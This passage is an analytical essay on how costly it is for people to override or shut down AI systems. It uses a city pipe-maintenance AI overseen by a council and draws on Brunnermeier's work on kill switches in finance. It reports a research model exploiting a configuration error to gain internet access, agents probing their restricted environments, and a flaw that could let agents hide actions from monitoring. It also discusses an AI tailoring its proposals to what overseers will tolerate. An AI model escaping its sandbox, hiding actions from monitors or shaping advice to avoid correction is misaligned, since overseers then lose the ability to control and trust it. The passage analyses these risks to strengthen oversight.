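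Brunnermeier expects the balance to change. He worries that AI agents, trained on much of what people have written, will learn how central bankers and regulators respond while remaining opaque to them. The pipe system would have years of council minutes to learn from, so a designer would be unwise to assume that it will judge people poorly.

One answer is to train the AI to ignore the override cost. It would propose the plan it considered best and let the council decide whether to override it. This gives up the advantage of accommodation, but in the monetary example that advantage is small when the cost is slightly above 0.5. In return, overrides do happen, and each one gives information about where the AI and the council disagree. The AI could still openly suggest a compromise, as long as it did not tailor the suggestion to what the council would tolerate.

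A random charge would also make the threshold harder to exploit. Suppose an AI gains whatever the council loses, but gets nothing if the council overrides it. With a known charge of 1, the AI takes 1 every time. If the auditor instead draws the charge at random between 0 and 2 after the AI has acted, the AI still does best to take 1, but the council overrides it half the time. The council's average loss, including the charges, falls from 1 to 0.75. Brunnermeier recommends the same approach for central banks, arguing that AI systems will see through any vagueness that follows a hidden pattern. However, a random charge would sometimes be too low to keep the council from giving in to its own temptation.

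### Costs that nobody chose

An override may have a high cost even if the council charges nothing for it. After some years of relying on the AI, the city may have fewer engineers, and those who remain may not know the condition of the pipes. If the council then stopped the system, nobody could find the leaks. Unlike a charge set by the auditor, this cost rises without anyone deciding to raise it.

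Suppose an unplanned override cost starts at 1 and grows by half each year. After two years it exceeds 2, the value of correcting an error, and after three it exceeds the temptation of 3. After eight years it is over 25, and the council would not stop the system even in the emergency, when stopping it is worth 20. An unplanned cost therefore blocks small corrections before it blocks temptation, and eventually blocks everything. It may also be highest in an emergency, when people need the system most.

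For this reason, Brunnermeier calls the idea of a "kill switch" for AI trading partly an illusion. Once automated traders supply most of a market's liquidity, human traders cannot replace them, and a sudden shutdown could leave firms without their hedges and cause further losses. He compares this to electronic payments, which cash could not replace everywhere, although some central banks keep emergency stocks of it. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked.

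OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 gives some idea of what stopping involves when outsiders do not yet depend on a system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company also resumed internal use of the frontier models.

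The 11-day pause shows that a developer can stop its most advanced work when it thinks the reason is good enough, but it is weak evidence that a developer could withdraw a widely used system. The pause stopped work inside the company and mostly hurt the developer itself. Withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and software firms used every day would hurt all of them, and they would press for its return.

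OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The Straits Times reports that in October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A company losing research time every day has a reason to judge its own repairs leniently, even if OpenAI judged them correctly here.

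Competition also adds to the override cost without anyone planning it, since a developer that stops alone falls behind the others. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an opinion article in Just Security, describes the change as gutting the company's central safeguard. A promise is weak if its maker can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep, as with Jensen's government that can replace its central banker at will.

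The most direct remedy is to keep an alternative working. Brunnermeier proposes separate markets for human traders, which would make a kill switch more credible because essential trading could move to these markets. He also wants banks to be able to switch to rival or older models, and central banks to test what would happen if a widely used model failed or its supplier withdrew it. The city could similarly have its engineers run the repairs for a week every few months, which would preserve their skills and show the council what an override would cost.

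The council responds to the total cost of an override, so the auditor could subtract the cost of disruption from the charge. If stopping the system's current plan already costs the city 1 in disruption, the charge should fall from 1 to 0 for a verified error and from 8 to 7 otherwise. Once the disruption cost exceeds 2, even a free override is too expensive for correcting an ordinary error, and the city has to pay for a better fallback.
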